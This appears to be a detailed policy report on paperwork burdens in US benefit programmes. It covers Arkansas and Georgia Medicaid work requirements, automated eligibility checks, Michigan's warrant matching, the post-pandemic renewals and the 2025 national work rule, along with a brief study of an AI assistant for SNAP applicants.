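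Herd and Moynihan note that most people find an online form easier than a paper one, but that an online-only form shuts out people without a reliable connection or the skill to use it. Florida accepted unemployment applications only online in 2020, and Arkansas at first did the same with Medicaid work reports. Burden falls most when the agency does the work itself, by filling in forms with data it already holds or by enrolling people automatically. Social Security comes close to this. Meryl Mayo, whose husband died in the World Trade Center attack, was overwhelmed by applications for other kinds of support, but for Social Security she only had to make a phone call and fill out a simple form. The first checks to victims' families went out on October 3, 2001, about three weeks after the attack.

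Language models could reduce learning costs in particular. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, showed a prototype assistant to ten people who had been refused SNAP at least once. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on the SNAP and TANF policy manual of the Indiana agency that had hired IBM. Participants looked at a sample rejection letter, asked the assistant their own questions and discussed whether they would prefer it to a caseworker.

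Participants liked being able to ask the AI assistant about their own situation without waiting on hold, and some expected to feel less judged by a machine. But the assistant also created new work. Some said they would check its answers on a government website or by calling the SNAP office, and calling would put them back on hold. One said she would call to ask whether it was safe to give the assistant her case number. Five of the ten participants accepted its answers without checking, which saves effort only if the answers are right. Some also feared losing a caseworker who could advocate for them. One man had no lease to prove his housing costs, and his caseworker had suggested another way to document them.

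The study recorded people's opinions of a prototype and did not measure whether more of them got benefits. Its participants came from a Reddit forum about food stamps, and nine of the ten had a college or professional degree, so they were probably better equipped than most applicants to question a chatbot. Newer models will make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but better accuracy alone would not resolve the worries about privacy or the loss of a human advocate.

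A stronger test would copy the Pennsylvania trial, offering the assistant to a random group of eligible people and counting how many enroll and how many are still enrolled after their first renewal. It should also track the people who never open it. In Pennsylvania the neediest people did not call even when a trained person was waiting to fill out the form for them, and an assistant that waits for questions would probably miss many of the same people. This kind of uneven gain has a precedent. Average burdens in American benefit programmes have fallen over the past 30 years, while inequality in who bears them has grown, as Herd and Moynihan found in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?*

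## Work requirements that depend on reporting: Arkansas and Georgia

Indiana made it harder to prove facts that its programmes had always required, whereas a work requirement adds a new fact to prove. To receive the benefit, people must work or do a similar activity, unless they are exempt, and they must separately give the agency evidence that they meet the requirement.

If David earns his $1,500 a month at $15 an hour, he works 100 hours, well over the 80 that Arkansas and Georgia have required of people on Medicaid. He could still lose his coverage for failing to report those hours, which would be a wrongful denial. A neighbor with no job and no exemption would lose his too, but not wrongfully, because the rule was meant to exclude him. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper on how the Congressional Budget Office forecasts health coverage, likewise distinguishes between a work requirement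 shrinking the group that qualifies and its paperwork reducing enrollment among those who still do.

### Arkansas, June 2018 to March 2019

In January 2018 CMS invited states to test work requirements under section 1115 of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary waive Medicaid rules for experiments likely to promote the programme's objectives. Arkansas was the first state to start, in June 2018, with adults aged 30 to 49 in its expansion group, and it added those aged 19 to 29 in January 2019.

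Each month, a person had to complete 80 hours of work, job search, job training or community service, or qualify for an exemption. The exemptions covered pregnancy, disability or medical frailty, full-time study, caring for a child or another household member, and treatment for substance abuse. The state explained these rules in letters and fliers.

Arkansas searched data it already had for signs of employment or disability and excused about two thirds of enrollees from reporting. The others had to report every month through a website that the state shut down each night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and they could not report by telephone until December. Anyone who went three months in a calendar year without a satisfactory report lost coverage and could not return until the following January. The first people to miss three months lost coverage at the start of September.

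By the end of the year about 18,000 people had lost coverage, or one in four of those subject to the rule, according to *Pain But No Gain*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Most of them had never submitted a report. If data matching excused two thirds of the people subject to the rule, then roughly three quarters of those who had to report for themselves lost coverage. This figure is approximate, because the removals accumulated over several months while people joined and left the programme. It still suggests that data matching provided almost all of the state's protection against wrongful denials, and that few people could rely on the reporting system.

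In March 2019 a federal judge stopped Arkansas's programme in *Gresham v. Azar*, a case enrollees brought against the health secretary. He ruled that the secretary had approved the experiment without properly considering whether it would help provide medical coverage, Medicaid's central purpose. An appeals court agreed in February 2020. In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, lawyers defending the approval argued that the secretary had properly considered people's health and independence as well. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never decided it, because the Biden administration withdrew the approvals. The dispute was about the secretary's power to grant a waiver, so the ruling offers little protection against the national requirement Congress enacted in 2025.

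### What happened to coverage

The best-known evidence comes from a telephone survey by Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*. The survey compared 3,004 low-income citizens aged 19 to 64, interviewed in November and December 2018, with 2,951 people interviewed in late 2016. About half of the 2018 sample lived in Arkansas, and the rest lived in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, nearby states with high poverty and no work requirement in effect.

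The researchers compared Arkansans in the age group subject to the rule with people in other states, to account for changes in coverage that might have happened anyway. They also compared them with Arkansans of other ages, who were not yet subject to the rule, to account for other changes in Arkansas. The table gives the share of each group with Medicaid or with a plan from the Affordable Care Act marketplace, which Arkansas used to cover most of its expansion group.

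| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, ages 30 to 49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Comparison states, ages 30 to 49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Comparison states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

In Arkansas, Medicaid coverage among people aged 30 to 49 fell by 10.7 percentage points relative to other ages, while in the comparison states it rose by 2.7. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjusting for characteristics such as sex and education. The plausible range is wide, from a loss of 3.2 points to a loss of 23.3, but the state's own count implies a similar drop. Arkansas had told nearly 17,000 people that they were off the programme, and Sommers and colleagues estimate that the state had about 140,000 low-income adults in this age group, which implies a drop of 12 points.

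The share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points in the same comparison, which means many people who left Medicaid did not find other coverage. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) used national survey data and found a smaller rise of 4.4 points, though the rise was 7.4 points among people below the poverty level.

Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, repeated the survey in late 2019, about nine months after the ruling. They concluded that most of the losses had reversed, because the coverage gap between the affected group and the other groups no longer differed significantly from the 2016 gap. In the unadjusted figures, however, coverage among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 rose only from 63.7 to 66.1 percent, recovering about a third of the original fall. Some of that rise may also come from new enrollees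 rather than people who had lost coverage. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that very few of the 18,000 regained coverage the next year.

In the 2019 survey, 117 Arkansans aged 30 to 49 had lost Medicaid or marketplace coverage at some point in the past year. Half reported serious problems paying off medical debt, 56 percent had delayed care because of cost, and 64 percent had delayed taking medication. All three rates were significantly higher than among people who had stayed covered. Some of the 117 probably lost coverage for ordinary reasons, such as a raise, so these figures are a better measure of the harm from losing coverage than of the effect of the work requirement.

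### What happened to work

Work did not increase. Between 2017 and 2018, the share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who worked at least 20 hours a week fell from 42.4 to 38.9 percent, and it fell by similar amounts in the comparison groups. The rule's estimated effect on the share with any job was a decrease of 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from a decrease of 8.7 points to an increase of 6.5. Sommers and colleagues also found no significant change in their follow-up, and the study using national data estimated a decrease of 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

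One reason is that nearly 97 percent of the target group had already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it began. Even if the rule had moved everyone else into work, employment would have risen by about three percentage points, too little for a survey of this size to detect reliably.

That share also gives an estimate of how many removals were wrongful. Of every 100 people subject to the rule, about 25 lost coverage. If only four of the 100 failed to meet the rule, as the 2018 interviews suggest, at least 21 of the 25 removals were wrongful. The four percent may be too low, because the researchers accepted people's word that they were disabled or looking for work, and because a person with irregular shifts might meet the rule in one month and not in three others. But if the true figure were 15, at least ten of the 25 removals would still have been wrongful. All 25 could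 have been correct only if at least 25 of the 100 had failed to meet the rule.

### Why people who qualified did not report

A third of people aged 30 to 49 with Medicaid or marketplace coverage had heard nothing about the requirement, and 44 percent of this group were unsure whether it applied to them. Some people outside the age range wrongly thought it applied to them. People without a high school diploma were less likely to know about the requirement than those with some college education.

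Only 49 percent of the people whom the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought they didn't meet the requirement. All 22 people who gave this reason did meet it, judging by their other answers. The group is tiny, but it suggests a problem that a better website would not fix. Someone who cares for a disabled parent may know that the state requires 80 hours of work and wrongly conclude, without ever logging in, that she doesn't meet the requirement.

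About a third of those who did not report lacked internet access. In the follow-up survey, only 11 percent of Arkansans preferred to report through a website on a computer, while 33 percent preferred a smartphone and 28 percent a telephone call. Of the 110 people who had dropped out of coverage, 36 percent had changed their address or phone number in the past year, and fewer than half of those had told the Medicaid office, so the state's letters or calls may not have reached roughly one in five.

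Many low-income Arkansans were also still confused about the rule months after it was suspended. In late 2019, 71 percent did not know whether it was in effect and 24 percent thought it was. Some of them may have stayed away from Medicaid because of a requirement that was no longer in effect.

### The defense of the rule and the weak points of the surveys

In September 2018 Seema Verma, then the head of CMS, said that the work requirements "are not some subversive attempt to just kick people off of Medicaid". She is quoted in *Study Confirms Work Reporting Requirements in Arkansas Don’t Work*, by Community Catalyst, an advocacy group opposed to the requirements. Verma also declined to draw conclusions from a few months of data. After the first survey, federal and state officials argued that employment needed to be tracked for longer and that many people who had lost Medicaid would later get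 private insurance.

The 2019 survey supported neither claim. Of the 117 people who had left coverage, 8 percent had insurance from an employer, 26 percent had none, and 56 percent were back on Medicaid or a marketplace plan. But the officials' point about time has some merit, because the court stopped the programme after about ten months and the follow-up could not show the effects of a rule in force for several years.

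Another argument is that Medicaid should concentrate on people who cannot support themselves. Paragon Health Institute (2025) contends that requiring able-bodied adults without young dependents to work would make the programme more sustainable and refocus it on the most vulnerable patients. Someone can accept this argument for a duty to work and still object to what Arkansas did, because the argument would justify the removals only if they had fallen mainly on people who could work and did not.

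Only about 14 percent of the people contacted for the 2018 survey completed it, and respondents were asked to recall their employment from a year earlier, which people remember imperfectly. The researchers had no access to individual enrollment records, so they could not say why any given person lost coverage. The coverage finding is more secure than the employment finding because it agrees with the state's own count and a separate national survey. The employment finding rules out a large gain but not a small one.

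Another reason for caution about the employment result is that a third of enrollees had never heard of the work requirement, so it could not have encouraged them to work. The Arkansas result is therefore little evidence of how people would respond to a requirement they understood.

### A longer record from SNAP

SNAP has had a time limit tied to work since the 1990s, and researchers have studied it with payroll records instead of interviews. During the 2010s, able-bodied adults under 50 without dependents could receive SNAP for only three months in any three years unless they worked or trained for about 20 hours a week. Virginia suspended the limit after the Great Recession and brought it back in 2013.

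In *Employed in a SNAP?*, Colin Gray, Adam Leive and colleagues (2023) compared Virginians just under 50, who faced the restored limit, with slightly older people who were exempt. The two groups were alike in most other respects, so a sudden difference at age 50 can reasonably be attributed to the rule. After 18 months, the rule had raised the share of existing participants who left SNAP by 23 percentage points, or 64 percent. It cut participation among the adults subject to it by 53 percent overall, and homeless people were especially likely to leave. The researchers found no significant effect on employment.

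The design avoids two of the objections to the Arkansas evidence because it does not rely on people's memories and follows them for longer under a rule that stayed in force. Its estimates apply most directly to people near 50, and younger adults may find work more easily. Payroll records also miss cash jobs. Older studies were somewhat more favourable to work requirements. Sommers and colleagues summarize research on SNAP and TANF as showing modest, short-lived gains in employment but no gain in income.

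### Georgia Pathways

Arkansas imposed its rule on people who already had coverage, while Georgia, which had not expanded Medicaid, built the rule into a new and smaller programme, Georgia Pathways to Coverage. The programme opened in July 2023 to adults aged 19 to 64 with incomes up to the poverty level who did not otherwise qualify for Medicaid. Applicants had to document 80 hours of work, study, training or community service in the month before applying, and members were then supposed to report every month. Georgia exempted no group, although it could make accommodations for a disability and excuse a lapse after an event such as a hospital stay.

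Georgia had forecast that Pathways would average more than 25,000 enrollees in its first year. Enrollment averaged under 3,500 over the first 15 months, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2025). It reached 7,463 in May 2025, and Newsday put it at 9,175 that August. It then grew faster, to about 16,000 by March 2026, according to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Georgia Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, and about 21,000 in November. Pathways is now in its fourth year and still below its first-year forecast. The governor's office had once projected 90,000 enrollees, according to Hallerman's *Georgia would be the first to expand Medicaid in years* (2026).

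Monthly reporting did not cause the shortfall, because Georgia paused all suspensions and removals for missed reports during those 15 months. CMS officials pointed to the proof people needed to enroll. Georgia's officials blamed a fall in the number of uninsured people and a two-year delay in opening, which meant the programme began while the state was rechecking everyone on Medicaid after the pandemic. They also said that 15,000 applicants had qualified for traditional Medicaid and were enrolled there. These explanations may all be partly right, but together they would have to account for a gap of more than 85 percent.

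*Pathways to Coverage*, from the left-leaning Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, estimates that the requirement to report hours and activities kept about 54 percent of interested Georgians from applying. That figure includes both people who lacked 80 hours and people who had them but could not document them, so it does not show how many were kept out by the paperwork alone. The institute's other figures are more clearly about paperwork. About 22 percent of denied applications and 30 percent of all removals had procedural causes, such as a missing document. *Georgia Pathways to Coverage Is Not Reaching Enough Georgians* (2026), from the consumer health group Georgians for Healthy Future, reports that 64 percent of the people who lost coverage at renewal had not returned their forms.

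GAO found that Georgia spent $54.2 million on administering the program and $26.1 million on medical care from October 2020 to March 2025. The federal government paid 88 percent of the administrative costs. Of the $54.2 million, $50.8 million went to changing the computer system that determines eligibility and enrolls people, and contractors did most of that work.

The two-to-one ratio partly reflects start-up costs. Georgia officials estimated that the delayed opening had raised administrative spending by 20 to 30 percent, and no one received care until 2023. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, the state reported $0.3 million for administration and $12.2 million for care. But that figure understates the cost of administering the programme, because from that year the state could report further system changes under its general Medicaid budget. GAO's total also leaves out $20 million in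 other federal money, which Georgia says it spent on advertising. ProPublica, using a broader count, put the cost of the programme at more than $86.9 million. CMS did not consider administrative costs when it approved the experiment, and Georgia did not estimate them in its application.

Governor Brian Kemp has defended Pathways as a way to cover "thousands of hardworking Georgians", and the Georgia Governor's Office (2025) counted 15,427 people served by September 2025. *Georgia Helped Inspire the Medicaid Work Rules* (Lumpkins and Whitehead, 2026) describes one enrollee, Trey Wright, a 27-year-old in the rural city of Jesup, who could finally see a primary care doctor regularly and saved more than $1,700 a year on allergy shots. Pathways covers people who would have had no coverage under Georgia's old rules, but far fewer than a full expansion would have covered.

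Since October 2025, members have had to report their activities only when they apply and at annual renewal, according to the Georgia Department of Community Health's *Important Program Updates* (2025). Parents and guardians of children under six who are on Medicaid now qualify without other activities. Enrollment more than doubled in the next year or so, probably because of the new route for parents and the advertising campaigns rather than the end of monthly reports, which the state had not been enforcing. Nobody has yet measured how much the new route and the campaigns each contributed.

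Unless the federal government renews it, Georgia's Pathways programme will expire at the end of 2026, just before the national requirement begins. States may delay that requirement until the end of June 2027, according to *CMS gives states another 6 months to implement Medicaid work requirements* (LaPointe, 2026). The national rule exempts more people than Georgia does, including certain caregivers and those who are medically frail or in treatment for addiction. Georgia estimated that these exemptions would raise Pathways enrollment to nearly 120,000 by June 2028, about six times its present size. The state was asking Washington to pay a larger share of the cost at the time, so it had a reason to overestimate. Even so, the estimate implies that much of the enrollment shortfall came from Georgia exempting fewer people, in addition to the difficulty of proving compliance.

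### What better data could change

In 2018, Arkansas used the data it had to excuse two thirds of enrollees from reporting. If better matching had excused 90 percent, and the people left to report had lost coverage at the same rate, about eight in every 100 enrollees would have lost it instead of 25. The ten in every 100 still left to report are likely to include people with cash jobs, irregular hours or unpaid care work that leaves little trace in official records. They might lose coverage at a higher rate than the people who had to report in 2018, many of whom had ordinary jobs that the state failed to find.

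Ohio and Arkansas have proposed work requirements that don't rely on monthly reports. GAO describes a 2025 proposal from Ohio to check compliance at enrollment and renewal through its eligibility system, with help from an outside data company. Arkansas proposed using data matching to decide which enrollees were "on track" towards personal health and economic goals, then offering coaching to the others. The suggested factors included income, employment history and length of enrollment. Arkansas enrollees would not have to file a monthly form, but a person judged "not on track" would have to understand and contest a classification instead of an hour count.

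No state has tested whether easier reporting alone would prevent most losses. Michigan came closest, designing its letters and reporting system around the people who would use them. Trained helpers interviewed for *Health Navigator Perspectives on Implementation of Healthy Michigan Plan Work Requirements* thought the system seemed easy to use, but they found the policy hard to explain and expected many people to lose coverage. A court stopped the programme in March 2020 before the state had removed anyone, so their prediction was never tested.

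Georgia's experience suggests that reducing the number of reports is not enough if people must still prove 80 hours before they can enroll. Data matching has to work for applicants too, and an agency usually has less data on people who have never been enrolled.

The effect of a work requirement also depends on the economy. Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment?* notes that unemployment in Arkansas never rose above 3.7 percent while the rule was in force, a level below the national rate in 89 percent of months since 2000. In a recession, more people would need Medicaid, fewer would have 80 hours of work a month, and payroll records would automatically verify compliance for a smaller share of enrollees.

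## Verifying eligibility from existing records

Arkansas could excuse two thirds of its enrollees from reporting because it already had records of their work or disability. A 2012 federal rule requires states to start every Medicaid renewal by attempting ex parte verification, which relies on a similar search of existing records.

The eligibility system pulls information from the case file, queries outside databases and compares the results with the limit for the person's group, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors' *Ex Parte Explained*. Caseworkers can also do these steps by hand. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families (2025) found that in 29 states the system completes more than half of ex parte renewals on its own.

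### What the records cover

A record helps verify eligibility only if it belongs to the right person. States can check a Social Security number with the Social Security Administration through the Federal Data Services Hub, which has linked states to federal databases since 2013. A Social Security number identifies someone far better than a name, which more than one person may have.

Income and health records differ widely in age and coverage:

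| Source | What it shows | How old it is | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State wage file | Wages that employers report each quarter | Often several months | Gig, self-employed and cash workers; new hires until the next report |
| Federal tax data | Annual income, including declared self-employment | As old as the last tax return | People who did not file |
| Commercial payroll data | Pay in each pay period | Days or weeks | Anyone whose employer does not contribute records |
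| SNAP records | Income that a SNAP agency has verified | As old as the last SNAP review | Households not on SNAP |
| Medical claims | Diagnoses and treatment, which can help show that someone is medically frail | As old as the last billed visit | People who have not seen a doctor |

If David's renewal opens on October 1, 2027, the newest full quarter in the wage file will probably be April to June, and his latest tax return will cover 2026. Heavy overtime in May could make him appear to be over the limit even though his September pay was well under it. A coworker hired in August would not appear under that employer. The delay can also help someone who no longer qualifies, because a raise in August would not show up either. An annual figure is even less reliable for judging a single month, as Australia found when it averaged people's yearly income to calculate debts.

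Payroll data could settle David's case, but only if the warehouse contributes its records. States often check this source last because they have to pay for it. Since July 2024 they have paid a quarter of the cost when they use it through the Hub, and the federal government has paid the rest.

When sources disagree, the state's rules determine which one the system uses. If no source confirms that the person qualifies, the state sends a renewal form, though some states count the absence of any records in the person's favour. Brooks and colleagues report that half of states renew people who report no income if the databases show none either, and that 15 states renew people who report income below the poverty level when nothing contradicts them. These options help people who work for cash, whose pay rarely appears in any database, but they also allow people who hide their earnings to be renewed.

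In early 2023, 26 states were not prepared to run ex parte reviews for certain groups, such as older and disabled people, according to GAO (2024). People in these groups could therefore have lost coverage for not sending information the state already had.

### Why a match can confirm but not refute

In the invented state with 100,000 renewals, the records confirmed 74,000 people and left 26,000 unconfirmed, of whom 21,000 were eligible. Failing the check therefore lowered a person's chance of being eligible only from 95 percent to 81 percent. Even if the records had wrongly confirmed 1,000 ineligible people, nearly 99 percent of the confirmed group would have been eligible. A match is therefore strong enough evidence to decide a case, but missing matches are mostly due to incomplete databases.

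A record that contradicts what a person told the agency, such as wages of $1,950 against a limit of $1,800, is stronger evidence of ineligibility than a search that finds no record. But the record may be out of date, reflect one unusual month or belong to someone else, so the agency needs more information to know whether the record or the person is right.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If the state wrongly confirms that someone is eligible, it pays for their coverage until a later check catches the error. If it wrongly cuts someone off, that person may go without medicine or food and must notice the mistake and prove it. Contacting the person before ending benefits costs the state a letter and a few weeks of benefits.

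Confirming eligibility from existing records lets some errors through at taxpayers' expense, because a state using outdated wage data will renew people who have since found better jobs. The National Association of Medicaid Directors says more research is needed on how automated renewals affect accuracy. The best remedy is fresher data. Requiring paperwork from everyone would catch some of these people, but the 74,000 would again be at risk of losing coverage by missing a letter.

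Federal policy applies this distinction unevenly. A 2024 rule would have given people at least 30 days to respond to data suggesting they no longer qualified for Medicaid, but the 2025 budget law delayed its enforcement for ten years. The law also requires states, from January 2028, to check enrollees against the federal death file at least quarterly. States may treat a match as proof of death without contacting the person, though they must restore coverage if the person turns out to be alive. A death record is usually good evidence, but a letter would be a cheap way to let people wrongly listed as dead correct the error.

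### Michigan's match against warrant records

In Michigan, a match with a warrant record was enough to end a person's food aid. A 2011 state law barred public assistance for anyone subject to arrest on an outstanding felony warrant. From January 2013, the state's computer compared its list of recipients with the state police's warrant records. According to *Barry v. Corrigan*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the state disqualified people based on a match between their name and a warrant. The system then set the case to close, scheduled the end of benefits and produced a notice.

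Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man in Detroit, received $186 a month in food assistance. According to the federal appeals court's decision in *Barry v. Lyon* (6th Cir. 2016), he got a notice in December 2012 that his benefits would end because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother, Elaine, took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with them. On January 31, 2013, a judge at the state agency ordered his benefits reinstated.

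In May, a state employee looked Walter up in the police database, found a 1989 warrant in his name and confirmed the match. His caseworker wrote that she "had to follow procedure and close the case again". His July benefits arrived only after he sued. The warrant came from an arrest about 25 years earlier, when his brother gave Walter's name. In September 2014 Walter's name was still in the database, and Elaine took him to the police for the third time.

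A person had reviewed Barry's case, but only by consulting the database that had produced the mistake. The judge's ruling in January did not correct the police record, so the next search found the same warrant. Checking a match properly requires evidence from another source, such as the fingerprints, and a way to keep a corrected error from recurring.

Other people in the lawsuit had similar trouble. Donitha Copeland, who had reported her identity stolen, lost her benefits over a warrant for bad checks in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. She had to travel there and spend eight hours in jail before photographs cleared her.

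The state argued that the harm came from faulty police records, which the plaintiffs should have challenged. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because nobody lost food assistance until the state acted on those records. It also held that even a correct match would not justify disqualification, because federal law disqualifies people who are fleeing to avoid prosecution and whom the authorities are actively seeking, and a warrant alone proves neither. Under the main test in a federal rule that took effect in November 2015, a person must have a felony warrant, know or have reason to expect it, have acted to avoid arrest, and be someone the police are actively seeking. Michigan's computer could establish only that a person had a felony warrant.

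The courts barred the state from automatically disqualifying people because of a warrant. According to *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* (2023), by the ACLU of Michigan, which helped bring the case, the class covered about 20,000 people and the ruling cleared the way for an estimated $60 million in back benefits. The class included people with genuine warrants who were not fleeing, as well as people who had been misidentified.

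In *Due Process on Hold*, a study of overloaded SNAP call centers, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) see Michigan's failure as the simpler kind to repair because the state could just remove the match. Removing it would end the unlawful rule, but a state that wants to find people who really are fleeing could instead keep the match as a lead and have someone investigate the other three facts before changing anyone's benefits.

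### Renewals after the pandemic

The largest test of record checks came in Medicaid. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they keep nearly everyone enrolled. Enrollment in Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which covers children in families with somewhat higher incomes, grew from 71 million to 94 million. In April 2023, states resumed removing people, a process officials called the unwinding.

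By September 2024, states had completed 89.0 million reviews and ended coverage in 26.8 million of them, or 30 percent, according to GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*. About 70 percent of these removals, or nearly 19 million, were procedural. KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*, which counted slightly fewer removals, put the procedural share at 69 percent.

No one knows how many of the 19 million were eligible. Many had found jobs with insurance during the three years without checks and had no reason to answer. About 14 percent of the people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 had returned by March 2024. Total enrollment fell by only 14.7 million, partly because of these returns and partly because new people joined.

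The share of renewals that states completed automatically from existing records ranged from 7 percent to almost 100 percent. In five of the six states that removed the smallest share of people, more than 65 percent of renewals were automatic. Other policies also mattered. Maine, which had the lowest removal rate at 8 percent, had paused procedural removals for a year.

CMS data show that in July 2023 states automatically renewed 30.7 percent of the people due for renewal. Those people made up 59.4 percent of everyone renewed. Officials report both rates, which are easy to confuse. The lower rate is the better measure of how many people avoided paperwork because states used existing records, since the higher one leaves out everyone who lost coverage or was still waiting for a decision.

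### Software that tested households instead of people

Some states ended people's coverage despite having records that confirmed they were eligible. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), an August 30 letter to every state, explained that some systems ran the ex parte check on the whole household, although eligibility is determined for each person. If one member needed to send more information, these systems requested a form covering everyone and ended everyone's coverage if it wasn't returned.

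Children were the most exposed because their income limits are much higher than adults'. For example, a mother of two who earns $45,000 in a state that has expanded Medicaid is over the adult limit of about $37,700, but her children qualify under the median children's limit of about $69,700. The state can renew the children's coverage from the wage file alone. Faulty software would instead send the family a form, which the mother might ignore because she knows she earns too much to qualify herself. Her children would then be uninsured, and the state would count them as procedural removals, as it would for any family that did not reply.

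CMS told states to stop these removals, to restore coverage from the date it ended and not to ask for proof of eligibility for the gap. A state that could not quickly tell which family members the fault had affected had to reinstate the whole household. By September 21, 30 states, including the District of Columbia, had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

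The US Digital Service, a federal team of engineers and designers, found other coding mistakes when it went to eight states to examine their renewal software. Luke Farrell, one of its leaders, describes the work in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. One error was multiplying quarterly income by 12 to get an annual figure. For David, who earns $4,500 a quarter, that would give $54,000 a year instead of $18,000 and put him far over the limit.

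Farrell and his co-authors later compared four of these states with others that had not received help. They estimate that the repairs raised automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points and all renewals by 7.7 points, and cut procedural denials by 8.3 points. Because total renewals rose less than automatic ones, about two thirds of the additional automatic renewals probably went to people who would otherwise have renewed by returning a form. The rest would probably have lost coverage. Farrell helped with the repairs he was evaluating, but the estimates account for other states' progress over the same period.

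### Renewal practice since the unwinding

States have kept many of the changes. Brooks and colleagues found that 33 had permanently adopted at least one of the temporary renewal options from the unwinding, and that 15 now enroll or renew people using income that SNAP has already verified. CMS still requires states to report renewal outcomes, which they did not have to do before 2023. It has given all states until December 31, 2026 to show that they comply with the renewal rules, including those that relied on temporary fixes for faults such as the household test.

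The national automatic renewal rate rose from about 30 percent when the unwinding began to over 55 percent when it ended, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors. Rates still varied widely between states in 2026, from less than 25 percent to more than 75 percent, according to StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems*. Arizona, among the highest, reported 82 percent in 2024.

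These differences will matter more when adults in the expansion group start renewing every six months. The records will probably miss mostly the same people each time, because someone who drives for an app or cleans houses for cash in January will often still be doing so in July. If a quarter of these people failed to return any given form, about 44 percent would fail to return at least one of the two they received in a year.

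## The national Medicaid work requirement and Nebraska's first results

In July 2025, six years after a judge stopped the Arkansas experiment, Congress made work a condition of Medicaid in most of the country. The requirement is part of a large budget law, Public Law 119-21, also known as H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act or the Working Families Tax Cut. CMS set out the details in June 2026 in an interim final rule, which an agency can issue without first proposing it for comment. Most states must start by January 1, 2027. Nebraska started in May 2026, so it has the first results under the national design.

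### Who must meet the requirement and what counts

The requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group, which has about 20 million members. According to Families USA (2026), a consumer health advocacy organization, 40 states and the District of Columbia cover this group, which has an income limit of $22,025 a year for a single person. The requirement also applies in Georgia, Tennessee and Wisconsin, which cover some similar adults without a full expansion, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). The other seven states, including Texas and Florida, are unaffected.

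A person can meet the requirement by doing 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme in a month, by studying at least half-time, or by combining these activities to reach 80 hours. An income of $580 a month, equal to 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, is also enough, regardless of hours worked.

David, who earns $1,500 a month, passes on income alone. At $15 an hour, he would pass with 39 hours of work, about half of what the law nominally requires. The income test is also easier to automate, because a Medicaid agency already has to check income but otherwise has no reason to know how many hours someone worked.

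Smaller incomes count toward part of the requirement. For someone who earned $380 in the month, dividing by $7.25 gives 52 hours, leaving 28 to prove, perhaps by volunteering at a food bank and getting a signed letter from its manager. The state may find the $380 in a wage file, but no database is likely to show the volunteering. Someone who earned $570 would be less than an hour and a half short but would still have to prove the remaining time.

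The law lets each state choose how many months of compliance to require. At application, the state requires one to three consecutive months immediately before the person applied. At renewal, it requires one or more months since the last decision, which need not be consecutive. The choice matters most to people with irregular work. A roofer who worked in April but not in May or June would pass a renewal in a state that requires one month, but would be refused as a new applicant in July in a state that requires three.

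States can also check compliance between renewals. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions* reports that, in a survey from January to March 2026, seven states planned to start before January 2027 or to verify compliance more strictly than the law requires.

Many people in the expansion group are exempt, including parents and caretakers of a child under 14, people who are pregnant or recently gave birth, people in addiction treatment and people who are medically frail. People already meeting the work rules of SNAP or TANF can count as compliant without doing anything further for Medicaid.

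States may also temporarily excuse people because of a local hardship. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* lists three such exceptions in Nebraska: one for Dawson County, where a plant closed and unemployment is high, one for five counties hit by wildfires, and one for eight counties hit by storms and floods. The address in a person's case file can show whether they qualify, so these are among the easiest exemptions to automate.

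### The order of the checks

The state first searches the data it can access for a qualifying income, another qualifying activity or an exemption. If it finds one, the person passes this part of the renewal without being asked for anything. When David's renewal opens in October 2027, a wage file showing $4,500 for the second quarter would be enough for him to pass this part.

If the records are not enough, the state asks the person. How far it may then rely on self-attestation has been in dispute since before the rule came out. In May 2026 Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reported that 29 of 43 affected states planned to accept people's own declarations, nine were considering it and five did not want to. The center argued that the law leaves this choice to the states, so CMS would violate the law by insisting on verification.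 The rule, CMS (2026), requires states to use data and information that make their decisions auditable. States also have a reason to be cautious about self-attestation, because a payment with too little evidence behind it can count towards the 3 percent error penalty.

If the state still cannot verify compliance, it sends a notice of noncompliance and gives the person 30 calendar days to reply. The notice must explain how to show compliance or an exemption, and how to reapply after losing coverage. If the person doesn't reply in time or the evidence is insufficient, the state ends their coverage or denies their application.

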